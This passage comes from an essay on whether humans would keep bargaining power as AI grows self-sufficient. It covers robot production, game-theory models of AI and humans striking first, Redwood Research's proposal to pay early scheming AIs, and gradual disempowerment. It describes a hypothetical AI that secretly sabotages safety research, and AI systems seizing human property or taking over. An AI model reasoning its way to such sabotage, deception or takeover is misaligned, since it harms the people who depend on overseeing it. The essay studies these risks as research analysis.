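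Most of these robots don't do productive work. Counterpoint's figures, reported by 古 (2026) in *机器人开始“上班”了，但“顶班”还差最后几毫米* ("robots have started work, but are a few millimeters short of covering a shift"), show that more than 60% went to entertainment, education and collecting training data, while 19% worked as guides or in shops. Another 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing, about 4,000 robots in total for those two sectors.

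The same article provides a good deal of evidence for Lee's worry about upkeep. An advanced robot hand with touch sensors costs over 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), sometimes several times that, and lasts from a few weeks to three months in continuous factory use. One company said a cheaper hand broke after lifting a five-kilogram object about 50 times. Small errors also add up, so a robot that gets each movement right 99% of the time will complete ten in a row only about 90% of the time, and a hundred in a row about 37%.

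One maker's robots produce 0.5 to 0.7 times as much per hour as a person, but they could offset this by working longer hours. A robot with 0.6 times a person's hourly output, running day and night, would do more than 14 hours of human work a day if it needed no time for charging or repairs.

Robots' software is improving faster than their hands. The American company Figure tested robots on whole tasks, such as making a bed or folding towels, in 30 homes the robots had never been in. The robots succeeded in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a version trained without the company's recordings of human behavior, according to Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. That fits Cotra's view that brains are the main limit, although robots that fail 44% of the time are far from able to keep a chip factory open. In Chinese garment factories, robots have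 begun separating pieces of slippery fabric, which People's Daily Online (2026) calls a demanding test of dexterity in *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor*.

Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree, a large Chinese robot maker, says the remaining problem lies in the "last few millimeters," where the robot touches the object. 古 reports that he expects a solution within one to three years, though he has an incentive to be optimistic because his company sells robots. One cause is a shortage of good data on touch, which companies are already working to fix. Meta has published details of a thin glove that records the position of a worker's hand and the force at each fingertip. Clark imagines an AI paying people to wear such gloves while they do jobs for it, so that their work also teaches its robots.

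How many robots AI could rely on depends on how long they last as well as how many factories make. If output stays level, the number in service settles at yearly output times working life:

| Humanoids made per year | In service if each lasts 6 months | If each lasts 2 years | If each lasts 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 250,000 | 1 million | 5 million |
| 3 million | 1.5 million | 6 million | 30 million |
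| 10 million | 5 million | 20 million | 100 million |

Denain and Rivière estimate that the first row is about the most the world could make now, because each robot needs precision gears that are in short supply. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they estimate that factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. Making 10 million a year would take about as much factory space as 20 of Tesla's largest plants, and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run it. These estimates leave out robots that build other robots and superintelligent AI directing the work, both of which could speed up production.

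Even in the bottom row, the number of robots reaches Lee's 100 million only if they last ten years. But tens of millions of robots might be enough to replace the tens of millions of people in Cotra's guess, and the table includes totals in that range for robots that last two years. Judged on production alone, Cotra's ten-year forecast therefore seems possible. For it to come true, robots would also need hands that last much longer and the ability to do thousands of kinds of work that nobody has yet tried to automate.

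### Needing a small part of humanity

If Cotra's guess is right, AI already depends on only a small fraction of people. Fifty million would be about 0.6% of humanity. The real number is larger because these workers need farmers to feed them and doctors to treat them, but billions of people could stop working today and every data center would keep running.

People whom AI doesn't need get some protection because the people it does need are hard to separate from everyone else. The needed people live all over the world, and many have skills that are hard to identify from outside. AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed everyone today would also destroy itself. It could try to persuade or enslave the people with the right skills, but doing that to all of them would be much harder than doing it to a small group in one place. One reader replied that the AI Impacts post overstates these difficulties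 because it doesn't consider how an AI would try to solve them.

The argument is strong, but it only gives an AI a reason to keep enough people alive and working. Cotra thinks AI systems could take over the world and stay in control while depending on humans for important physical tasks. South Africa denied Black workers the vote for most of a century even though its employers needed them. An AI that depended on human workers would have a reason to feed them, and also to prevent them from leaving or organizing.

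The fewer people AI systems need, the easier those people are to pay or coerce. If AI systems needed 5,000 technicians and 500,000 people could do the job, the systems could replace anyone who asked for better terms. If only those 5,000 could do it, they might become very rich, but the other eight billion people would still depend on the technicians' goodwill. Cotra worries that once AI systems need only thousands or hundreds of people, a few willing defectors or coerced workers would be enough for an AI takeover.

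AI may make these workers replaceable long before robots do. Cotra and Lee discussed a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and AI tells them what to do. The AI would supply the knowledge, so almost anyone with working hands could do the job. The cameras would also make it easy to see who was working slowly, so these workers would lack the protection that Mexico's dye makers had. Lee thinks this arrangement could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything at a reasonable cost. He believes it would still take tens of millions of people, and he hopes they would refuse. Something a little like this may already be starting at Meta, where a worker told WIRED that the company now wants "smart hands," people just capable enough to follow an AI's instructions.

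### Why the leverage would not last

A shortage of workers improves their bargaining position and also gives employers a reason to replace them. In a 2024 survey that Quartz cites, 51% of data center operators said they had trouble finding qualified candidates. For now, that probably means better pay for electricians. It also gives operators more reason to want robots that can change cables at any hour, and that reason would grow if technicians won better terms.

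Chipmakers have a similar incentive, but Lee doubts that replacing a chip factory's staff would be hugely profitable. It would save a few thousand salaries, and companies have probably automated most of the routine tasks already. Cotra replies that the larger gain would come from building more factories. AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make, and plans to build chip factories in the United States have faced a shortage of trained workers. Her argument is stronger for chips and power than for a remote quartz mine. The mine's few workers cost little and AI companies may barely know they exist, so their jobs might be among the last to be automated.

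Cotra expects regulation, habit and physical bottlenecks to delay automation in the AI industry by no more than a couple of years once the technology exists. If a supplier were slow to automate, AI companies could buy it or do the work themselves. Such automation would also weaken a safeguard that AI Impacts hoped for. An AI would have to practice running its own supply chain before it could safely do without people, and humans would notice this much more easily than a lie about its goals. But if companies automate the supply chain to save money, the AI would get that practice openly and with human approval.

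Humans would keep some leverage for a time after AI systems became self-sufficient. In a later post, Planned Obsolescence describes three stages for any industry. Today, removing all the humans from any major sector would stop it completely. At "adequacy," machines could barely keep the industry running without people. At "parity," losing the machines would do more damage than losing the people. At "supremacy," output would rise if the people left, as in chess, where a human partner now only slows a computer down. Cotra expects AI to go through these stages in AI research first and in chips and power later, so physical work would be the last thing AI needed people for.

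The earlier bargaining example shows how much the first stage would change. Suppose AI systems (A) and the people they need (B) make 100 a year together, and B alone makes nothing. If A alone also makes nothing, they split the 100 equally. If A becomes barely adequate and could make 5 alone, B still gets 47.5. If A's abilities stayed at that level, A would lose 47.5 a year forever by breaking with B, a loss with a present value of 950 at 5% interest.

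But A's abilities would probably keep growing. If A could raise what it makes alone from 5 to 100 over ten years, its loss from the break would shrink each year and end after the tenth. The total loss would be worth only a little over 200 today. People's work would be almost as valuable as before, but it would already protect them much less, because A could wait out the losses. Any agreement that relies on human labor for enforcement would therefore start to weaken as soon as AI could survive without people and expected to improve.

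## Proposals for trade between humans and AI systems

AI systems are currently property. Their owners may copy, retrain or delete them, and courts and police will enforce those rights. An AI with goals of its own would have little to lose by rebelling, since it could expect its owner to replace it anyway. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose letting such systems make contracts, own property and sue, so that they would have something to lose. The proposal is meant to protect humans, and the argument for it does not depend on whether AI can suffer. It applies to AI of moderate power, which might win a war against humanity but could not be sure of winning.

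### Why each side might strike first

A company would rather run a model that shares 80% of its goals than one that shares 40%, so it has a reason to shut down or retrain the second model. Either would stop that AI from reaching its goals, which gives it a reason to resist. If it resisted, the police and perhaps the army would side with the company, so the AI would face far more opponents than the company alone.

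Salib and Goldstein model this as a two-player game. Each player can leave the other alone or attack, which means trying to destroy or permanently disempower the other.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The payoffs in this example are invented, and only their order matters. If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and 0 by holding back. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The AI does better by attacking in both cases, and the same is true for humans. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if both had held back, a situation game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

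A law against deleting AI systems would not reliably solve the problem. Suppose that under such a law, an AI got 1,500 by obeying its owners, who got 3,500 from its work. The AI would rather obey than fight for 1,000, and humans would rather exploit it than leave it alone for 3,000. But this is possible only because defeating a peaceful opponent is worth 5,000, which the two sides can divide. If it were worth 3,999, no division could give the AI more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000. The AI's gains would also be losses for humans, so it would have reason to expect them to go back on the law later.

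### How contracts could make peace pay

Trade can make both humans and AI systems better off. An AI needs computing time for almost any goal, and humans own the computers, so it might design a vaccine in exchange for time on them. Today no court would enforce that bargain, and the AI's owner could confiscate whatever the AI earned.

In Salib and Goldstein's example, an honest exchange is worth 3 to each side and no exchange is worth 1. Without courts, a side that takes the goods without paying gets 5 and leaves the other with 0, so nobody trades. If the victim can sue, the cheater gets only 2, so both sides do better by keeping their word. Property rights let the AI keep what it earns. The right to sue over damage stops people from threatening to destroy the AI unless it works for less. Corporations already have all these rights.

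A contract not to attack each other would be useless, because a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein rely instead on ordinary contracts for trade. In their example, each side gains 3 from an exchange, while a successful attacker gains 5,000. But the two sides can trade repeatedly, and an attack ends the trading. After 1,667 exchanges each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking.

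This sum treats income in the distant future as equal to income today. Salib and Goldstein write that allowing for the difference would generally just require more exchanges, but no number is enough if they happen too rarely. At 5% interest, one exchange a year, yielding 3 each time, is worth only 60 today even if it continues forever. To be worth 5,000, trade would have to bring in 250 a year, which would take 84 exchanges. They expect billions of contracts, so that might be easy. But peace would then depend on how large the yearly gains from trade are compared with what an attacker could seize, as in the inequality for groups A and B.

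The model also assumes that an attacker ends up with 5,000 in total, no matter how much it has already earned. After 2,000 exchanges an AI would have 6,000, and attacking would cut that to 5,000. A real attacker might keep most of its earlier profits and take the humans' profits as well. Then only the prospect of losing future trade, not the profits it had already made, would give it a reason not to attack.

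Even when trade is the best outcome, each side has to trust the other. An AI that expects humans to attack still gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and 0 by waiting. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant the rights early, while humans could still dominate AI systems, because giving something up would make humans' peaceful intentions easier to believe.

### If both sides can see the end coming

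Salib and Goldstein admit that their proposal would do nothing about an AI so powerful that it had little to fear or gain from humans. If the first AI considered for rights is like that, they write, "We are dead either way." Rights could make matters worse if a moderately powerful AI used its earnings to become unbeatable. They would therefore forbid AI systems to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve themselves without human oversight, and would deny them any general right to privacy or to copy themselves.

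The proposal also needs trade to have no foreseeable end. Suppose both sides know that human work will be worthless to AI after ten years. In the tenth year neither has any future trade to lose, so both attack. Each can predict this in the ninth year, so neither has a reason to keep the peace then either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so both attack today.

In *44*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2025) suggested to Salib that both sides might expect AI to become far stronger, because AI is easier to improve than people are. Humans would then have a reason to strike while they could, which would give AI systems a reason to strike first. Salib agreed that a predictable end in the near future would probably mean conflict now, and said people should be "medium worried." His main reply was that human work may stay useful for much longer than most people expect.

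Salib said the argument requires at least that it not be obvious that human work will become useless. Filan asked whether people should then avoid investigating the question. Salib thought it was probably better to know, and suggested using the years of profitable trade to prepare for what comes later. For example, humans could grant an AI rights on condition that it accept rules to slow AI progress. The AI would give up a chance of winning everything in return for a safer future.

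An uncertain end is less dangerous than a known end date, but it still makes trade less valuable. If there were a 10% chance each year that trade would end for good, the 250 a year in the example would be worth about 1,500 today instead of 5,000. An AI that had read Cotra and Lee's forecasts of self-sufficient AI would have good reason to doubt that trade would last forever.

### Why take less than everything?

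Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants only to find prime numbers. It is better than people at every task but hires them to look after its servers, because it would rather spend its computing power on primes. This is the argument from comparative advantage again, and they accept that it fails if the AI is short of something people need to live. An AI short of energy would do best to take over the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark." They hope that a very capable AI would end the shortage by building fusion reactors. But it might just as easily learn to make chips cheaply, leaving energy as its only remaining shortage.

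Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, made a more basic objection in a 2024 essay. He argued that comparative advantage explains why two parties can do better by trading than by ignoring each other, but doesn't show that the stronger party would do worse by killing the weaker one and taking its land.

In the earlier example of a fully automated economy, human work was worth 100 a year. Suppose AI systems could produce 150 a year with the land and energy that people use. If the AI systems took these resources and people died, the economy would lose 100 and gain 150, so total output would rise by 50. The AI systems' own gain would be larger if they had been paying for the work.

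| Wages people receive | Yearly gain to AI from taking | Cost of conflict that would deter it, at 5% interest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 150 | 3,000 |

The more people are paid, the more danger they are in, as with the rich shippers in India's ports. In Restrepo's model, people receive the full value of their work, so AI systems would lose nothing if those people were gone.

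People could instead rent the land and energy to the AI systems for 120 a year. They would earn 20 more than they did by working, and the AI systems would gain 30, so both sides would be better off, provided that people could buy what they needed to live. But the AI systems could have the whole 150 by taking the resources, so they would pay rent only if fighting were expensive or something else held them back. In *48* (Filan, 2026), an interview on the same podcast, Guive Assadi suggests that a shared interest in keeping property safe might restrain AI systems.

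Some people hope that AI would spare the Earth because it is such a small part of what an AI could have. The planet catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky replies that Bernard Arnault, a French businessman then worth about $170 billion, does not give people $77 just because they ask, although $77 is about the same fraction of his fortune as the Earth's share of sunlight. He is right that people seldom give things away just because they can afford to. But Arnault might well pay $77 to avoid a fistfight. If humans could do even slight damage, or if an AI cared about them a little, it might prefer to leave them the Earth.

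Salib and Goldstein describe how the threat of war shapes a bargain. If war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest, each could expect 40%. Any division that gave both sides more than 40% would be better for both than fighting. If the AI instead had a 99% chance of winning, it could expect 79.2% from a war, and humans 0.8%. Some peaceful division would still be better for both, but it might leave humans with barely 1%, and the AI might demand a new one whenever it grew stronger.

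In the interview, Salib pointed out that the United States could easily seize Guatemala's natural resources but buys its coffee instead, because force has drawbacks and trade is expected to continue. But trade did not protect Guatemala's elected government. In 1954 the CIA organized a coup against it after it took unused land from an American fruit company, and the coffee trade continued afterward. Historians disagree about whether the company's losses or fear of communism mattered more in causing the coup.

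Salib and Goldstein assume in their model that an attack ends all trade, but a victorious AI could keep people alive and force them to work.

### Would people be like ants?

People who doubt that AI would trade with humans often say that humans do not trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, argues that this is because we cannot explain deals to ants, not because they have nothing we want or nothing we could not simply take. Ants could do useful jobs, such as cleaning inside pipes, carrying glue into cracks and driving other insects off crops. They could also stay out of our kitchens in return for sugar.

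AI systems can already talk to people, so an inability to communicate would not stop them from trading with us. However, Grace expects that people will at some point be less useful to AI than ants that could communicate would be to us.

Filan doubted that a shared language would be enough for humans and AIs to trade. An AI might arrange its servers so intricately that a human sweeper could touch only certain parts, and only with a certain broom. Explaining this could take more effort than sweeping. Salib agreed that the effort of explaining can prevent trade, and that wages could fall too low to live on. The cameras and earpieces that Cotra and Lee discussed would make instructions easier to give, so explaining may not be the main obstacle for simple physical work.

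Being able to communicate also does not stop one group from taking what belongs to another. European settlers in North America bought furs from Native Americans for generations and still took their land when they wanted it for farms.

### What research on trade and war suggests

Salib and Goldstein support their case with research on human conflicts. They cite a 1999 review that found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite, though Barbieri, who co-wrote the review, found the opposite in a separate study. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But those voters could own only a few shares, which puts them in a very different position from an AI that could seize the whole company.

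They also cite Jha's study of Indian ports, but it supports them less than they suggest. Muslim merchants were safer there because their advantage was hard to copy or seize, whereas a very capable AI could copy most human work and seize most human property.

The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that a state that relies heavily on trade has good reason to keep the peace while it expects the trade to continue. If it expects to be cut off, the same reliance gives it a reason to fight before it grows weaker. Japan bought about four fifths of its oil from the United States until an American embargo in the summer of 1941, and it attacked Pearl Harbor that December.

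In Copeland's theory, the danger of conflict comes from the side that needs the trade more, which between humans and AI would increasingly be the humans. A government that expected to lose its influence over AI might try to shut the systems down while it still could, and an AI that predicted this might act first. Unequal dependence could therefore lead to conflict even if AI systems would have preferred to keep trading for a while.

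### Paying early AI systems for help

Humans would have a much stronger bargaining position with an AI too weak to take over. *Making deals with early schemers* (Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris, Redwood Research, 2025) proposes paying such systems to help prevent a takeover by later ones. A "schemer" is an AI that secretly works against its developers to pursue its own goals.

In their scenario, a company has a model in March 2028 that would like to seize power but knows it cannot. It mostly does its job but sabotages research that might expose it. The company never finds out, and in December it starts using a more capable model, which eventually leads to an AI takeover.

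The first model gains little from this, because its successor will replace it and may not share its goals. It could try to shape the successor's goals, but it would have to do so in secret, and its own developers had already failed to shape its goals. Humans still control money, computers and other things it may want. In return for some of these, it could admit to scheming, stop its sabotage and point out security holes.

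Suppose an early AI has a 0.5% chance of taking over and a later AI has a 40% chance. Humans promise the early AI 2% of all future resources if it helps them and they stay in control. If the early AI gives up its own attempt and its help cuts the later AI's chance to 20%, humans have an 80% chance of staying in control. The early AI can then expect 1.6% of future resources instead of 0.5%, and humans can expect 78.4% instead of 59.5%.

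But if the AI thinks there is only a one in four chance that humans will pay, the offer is worth 0.4% to it, and it should refuse. Humans could double the offer to 4%, which would be worth 0.8%. Redwood Research warns that an implausibly generous offer might look like a trick.

### What would make a human promise believable

An early AI's help is valuable, but once it has revealed what it knows, it has little left to withhold. The Roman plebeians were in much the same position when the Senate promised them debt relief, and they ended up with tribunes instead of another promise.

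Redwood Research proposes a foundation whose trustees would represent the AI's interests. The trustees could sign enforceable contracts, which AI systems cannot do. The developer would pay the foundation, so the AI would not have to rely on the developer's word alone. Most of the money would stay invested until humans had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. The trustees could then spend it on what the AI wanted, as long as this was legal and did not endanger people.

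Keeping small promises now would help make larger ones believable. Developers could start with deals that reward an AI as soon as its behavior improves. Setting aside money and publishing the terms would also help, because later models might learn about both in training. Developers damage their credibility when they train models on invented facts, because a model that knows about this practice has reason to suspect that an offer is invented too.

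*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, a later essay that builds on this proposal, examines that suspicion in detail. Researchers have already offered Anthropic's Claude a deal to reveal its objections to a company policy. A model that thought such an offer was a test, and expected retraining instead of payment, might hide its objections. The essay suggests giving AI systems evidence that would cost more to fake than the deal would cost to honor. A model that does AI research might be able to judge how hard the evidence would be to fake, because it would know how well the methods for planting false beliefs work. The essay tentatively suggests halting some research on those methods, so that AI systems have a better chance of recognizing a real offer.

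Even an AI that believes the offer may doubt that it will get to keep the money. A company could open a bank account for it and hand over the password, but humans could still freeze the account. Perhaps few people would object, because they would not expect their own accounts to be frozen next. Payments that humans cannot reverse would avoid this problem, and one way to make them is to let the AI spend its money right away. But an AI might use money or computing time to become more dangerous, so the payments that are easiest for it to trust may also be the riskiest for humans.

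The people making the offer may also lack the authority to keep it. An AI company cannot bind its government or future generations, so it has no clear right to promise 2% of the future. Deals that both sides can complete within weeks, using money the company already has, depend much less on such authority. These would work best for buying evidence of scheming, which humans could check at once. A promise not to take over is much harder to check, and the AI could break it later.

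There may also be little time to make such deals if AI improves very quickly, because systems could soon go from too weak to need a deal to too strong to accept one. Developers would therefore need to set up the foundation, secure the money and build a record of keeping promises beforehand. An early AI that accepted a deal would have a reason to want humans to stay in control, because a later AI that took over might never release the money.

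## Bargaining power that does not rest on useful work

Salib and Goldstein, and Redwood Research, propose deals that work only if humans have something to sell. If AI made human work and advice worthless, people could still own property, vote, withhold permission and make a conflict damaging for the other side. Some of these would restrain the people who own AI but not AI systems acting on their own behalf. All of them depend on someone who is able and willing to enforce them.

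### Living as owners

Under full automation, income goes to whoever owns the machines, land and compute. Laine, one of the two writers who warn of an intelligence curse, expects ownership to bring more power than it does now. Money does not easily buy talent today, because talented people are rare, often hard for investors to identify, and often motivated by more than pay. The rocket company Blue Origin started two years before SpaceX and had more money for most of its history, yet SpaceX has far outperformed it. If AI did the work, people could run as many copies of the best engineer as they could buy compute for. People without money could no longer overtake the rich by being better at something, so Laine expects those who own a lot when full automation arrives to keep their lead permanently.

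Income from assets could replace wages for everyone only if everyone owned assets. The richest tenth of American households own close to nine tenths of household-held shares. A public fund like Norway's could spread the income more evenly, but people would then depend on their government to keep paying it out.

Someone also has to enforce ownership. In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht considers giving everyone a share of the world's compute and asks what would stop more powerful people from taking those shares away. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone who lives on dividends has no income left if she loses her shares. For now, courts and police protect owners from each other and from the government, and most voters want them to. If a few people controlled an automated police force, they would decide whose property to protect.

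Owners can also lose influence even if nobody takes their property. Suppose most owners reinvest everything they earn, so the world's property grows by 20% a year, while one family spends half its income, so its property grows by 10%. After 50 years the family is more than 100 times as rich, but its share of the world's property has fallen by about 99%. If AI systems could own property and wanted only to accumulate more, humanity could end up like this family. People would live in luxury, but withdrawing their investments would have little effect on the economy.

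### Would AI systems respect human property?

*Might law save us from uncaring AI* begins with a test much like the earlier inequality, in which a stronger party will take property that is worth more than the cost of stealing it plus whatever the owner would produce with it. Under this test, people whose work is worthless would usually lose their property.

Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI labs, thinks the test leaves out a major drawback of seizing property. In *The case for AI property rights*, he asks why the other 49 states do not seize Alaska's property, worth about $1 trillion. They could change the Constitution to allow it, and would easily win a war. But everyone else would then wonder who was next, and people who fear losing their property stop investing and working. His main example is Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks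 took over nearly all land and factories. He says in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the seizures cannot account for the whole decline.

In Assadi's view, property is a shared rule that protects each owner because it protects all of them. If AI systems could own property too, they would have a reason to keep the rule even when human work had become worthless. Salib and Goldstein's case for AI rights depends on AI systems wanting human workers, whereas Assadi's would still apply if people lived entirely on rent and dividends.

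Suppose people own 20% of all property and AI systems could seize it at no cost, dividing it in proportion to what each already has. Every AI would become 25% richer. If the seizure also created a 20% chance that the AI would later lose everything, it would only break even on average, because 80% of 125 is 100. In general, seizure pays only if the risk it adds for each AI is smaller than the share of property that people own. If people owned 1%, a slight fear of later loss would be enough to protect them. If they owned half, the added risk would have to be at least 50%, and almost nothing would make it that high. Human property would therefore be safest when people owned too little to have much influence.

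The argument also fails if AI systems can agree on a rule that protects them and excludes humans. In the interview, Filan suggested a rule that would respect the property of everyone who does useful work and cut out everyone who does not. An AI with a job would then have no reason to think it would be cut out next. Assadi replied that better models will eventually make today's AI systems obsolete as well, and that an AI expecting this would want owners who no longer work to keep what they have. His reply holds only if AI progress continues and older systems cannot keep up through upgrades. Assadi asked why people could not have upgrades too. Filan thought AI systems would be easier to upgrade, since engineers can record an AI's training data and examine all its artificial neurons.

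AI systems could also exclude humans for being human, though Assadi doubts they would. Societies can divide along many lines, and few of these divisions lead to wars of extermination. If many kinds of AI enter the economy gradually and work in mixed organizations with people, the line between humans and AI may not be the obvious one. Amazon is far better organized than someone selling ice cream on a beach, but it doesn't seize the seller's property. Assadi accepts that people would be in much more danger from a single dominant AI, from AI systems that could act together perfectly, or from a powerful AI society that appeared suddenly. He puts the chance of a runaway improvement in AI software at 5% to 10%.

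Excluding a group has harmed the excluders less reliably than Assadi suggests. He argues that when the United States drove the Cherokee from their land in the 1830s, the broken treaties made other tribes harder to negotiate with and the later wars more expensive. But Georgia had given away Cherokee land to white citizens by lottery, and they did not conclude that their own land would be taken next. South Africa's land laws kept Africans off most of the country's land, while white owners felt secure and foreigners kept investing in the mines. A rule that excludes one group can last for generations if everyone can see who belongs to it and nobody else expects to join it. A rule that excludes humans could last for the same reason, because even an AI that may become obsolete will not become human.

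Assadi's argument is therefore strongest where the line between humans and AIs is hard to draw, for example if some people had merged with machines or many companies had both human and AI owners. It is also a stronger argument against the risk of total seizure than against the risk of smaller losses. Assadi points out that the British did not confiscate all property in India, and that some royal houses kept their lands until 1948. AI systems might respect human property in principle and still tax most of it away.

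### Why retirees keep their income

Retirees live without working, and the economist Robin Hanson has compared humanity's future to retirement. In *Prefer law to values*, Hanson (2009) imagines choosing a foreign country to retire to. You would care less than a worker would about whether the locals valued your skills, but you would care a good deal about whether they obeyed the law and left your savings alone. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, he adds that if robots gain power gradually and keep respecting the law, they will have no more reason to exterminate us than we have to exterminate retirees.

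Retirees have several protections that humans might lack, including the vote. About three quarters of American citizens aged 65 or over voted in 2024, compared with about half of those under 25. Children will work in the future but cannot vote. In 2021 the United States temporarily increased its payments to parents. The increase lapsed at the end of the year, along with other pandemic aid, and child poverty rose from about 5% to more than 12%. Pensions continued as before. If governments supported people only for the work they could still do, we would expect them to protect children better than retirees.

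Retirees' votes protect their pensions only while the government can do what voters want. Greek retirees could vote, but Greece cut their pensions repeatedly after 2010 because the foreign lenders who kept the state solvent demanded savings.

Past work gives retirees a moral claim to their pensions, but their legal claim is often weak. In 1960 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Flemming v. Nestor* that paying Social Security taxes does not give workers a contractual right to a pension, so Congress may reduce their pensions.

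Workers also expect to grow old. Suppose people pay 10 a year into a pension system from age 25 to 65, then receive 20 a year until they die at 85. If the country abolished the system, a 60-year-old would save 50 in contributions and lose 400 in pensions. A 45-year-old would save 200 and lose 400. Ignoring interest, only someone just starting work would break even, so most workers, like the retirees they support, are better off keeping the system.

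After full automation, a small group of owners might pay to support everyone else, and these owners would never have expected to need support themselves. Voters could still force them to pay as long as elections worked. AI systems that had taken over would not answer to voters, and they would have even less reason than the owners to imagine themselves in a human's place. Their closest equivalent to a worker's fear of old age would be a fear of becoming obsolete.

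### How long would welfare last?

Leicht describes three views of what would happen to a rich democracy that no longer needed its people's work. One of them, the "thin veneer" view, is that governments support people only because people could strike or revolt. Support would end once that threat disappeared. People's spending would not protect them, since the money would come from the government.

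On the "deep utopia" view, people like to help each other and do more of it as they get richer. Mechanize holds this view and points to the long growth of charity and welfare. AI would also make goods cheap, so a small payment could buy a good life. Leicht replies that such a life may not be for sale, just as nobody today offers a medieval peasant's way of life, even though it would cost very little.

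Leicht prefers the "thick veneer" view that laws and habits would keep welfare going for years and then weaken. Taxpayers accept welfare partly because they work too and can imagine losing their jobs. A small class of owners might stop feeling that kinship with recipients and begin to see everyone else as freeloaders. If the owners then cut payments, people would have no leverage to restore them. Because the decline would be slow, it might be too late to act by the time anyone was sure of it.

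Leicht cites America's recent cuts to USAID, its foreign aid agency, as evidence that small sums are not safe. But the people who lost that aid could not vote in American elections, and the same government did not cut old-age pensions. The cuts show the danger of having no vote at least as clearly as they show fading sympathy. The thick veneer view does fit two historical cases. Tolerance in India's ports outlived the trade that had encouraged it, and British and American voters kept their rights after the draft ended. But people did not become useless in either case, so we don't know how long such habits would last if the people they protect were no longer needed.

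Votes may themselves depend on work. Borretti, in *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, argues that a group has a say in politics only if it can coordinate and can threaten either violence or a strike. Services make up about 80% of France's economy, but strikes in the other 20% can paralyze the country, so office workers benefit from the leverage of truck drivers and dockers. AI could do the work of those drivers and dockers, and AI surveillance could make coordination much harder. Borretti admits that his argument is hard to test because, if it is right, democracies will look healthy until they no longer need anyone. He thinks that if he is wrong, the most likely reason is that everyone with power prefers stability, which may also be why working people tolerate retirees' influence.

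### Institutions that drift

Kulveit and colleagues make a broader version of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They think economies, governments and cultures have served people mainly because they needed people to function. Companies needed workers and customers, states needed taxpayers and soldiers, and songs and ideas spread only if people passed them on. As AI takes over these roles, the institutions could slowly stop serving human interests, even if no AI ever tried to seize power. Losses of influence in one area would worsen losses in the others. For example, people with less money would have less influence on politics, and a culture produced mostly by AI might persuade them to hand over more decisions.

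*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* objects that people would still own capital after they stopped earning wages. If AI systems earned nothing, all income would go to human owners, and if they did earn wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50%. Most people might lose their power, but the essay argues that there is no good reason why the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose theirs. Truthful AI advisers could warn these leaders if asked, and the leaders would be few enough to reach an agreement. The essay estimates that if researchers solve the technical problem of making AI do what people want, all humans losing power this way is ten times less likely than a small group taking extreme power or misaligned AI causing a catastrophe.

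This is a strong objection to the claim that everyone would lose power, but it does little to show that the billions of people outside those few dozen would keep theirs. It also relies on taxes and property, which need a state to keep enforcing them, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the state would.

Defenders of the drift argument add that formal power can become empty. Britain's tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has no say in what it collects. However, British kings lost their power partly through open conflict. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I, and forty years later James II lost his throne. If AI systems displaced human rulers through similar conflict, people would probably notice.

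*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for leaving out this kind of conflict. In Jedlička's reading, they include plenty of feedback that makes the problem worse and none that slows it down, so society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. People react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. Jedlička thinks the largest disruption may come from the expectation of very powerful AI, before it arrives.

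### Refusing permission

Americans have already begun to resist the construction of data centers. On November 3, 2026, local voters in ten states favored limits in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the subject (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*).

| What voters did | Measures |
|---|---|
| Approved full or partial bans | 17 |
| Approved six-month pauses | 3 |
| Approved zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 |
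| Rejected rezonings and other measures that would have helped data centers | 6 |
| Opposed data centers in non-binding votes | 9 |
| Rejected a review requirement (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 |

In *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, Betz (2026) lists electricity costs, local control and the speed of AI construction among voters' concerns. These voters had a legal say over land that the AI industry wanted, though few of them had any work to withhold from the industry.

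Some towns used their say to ask for better terms instead of refusing. Perry, Ohio, will require developers of very large data centers who want certain tax breaks to give the community financial guarantees. In Grove City, Ohio, projects that use more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day will need voters' approval and have to meet community impact standards.

A town's bargaining power depends on where else the developer could build. If a site is worth $30 million more to a developer than the next best one, the town can ask for up to $30 million before the developer leaves. Neighboring towns could ask for more if they acted together, but each would be tempted to make its own deal. A few dozen local votes will not stop the industry, because so many other projects are under way across the United States.

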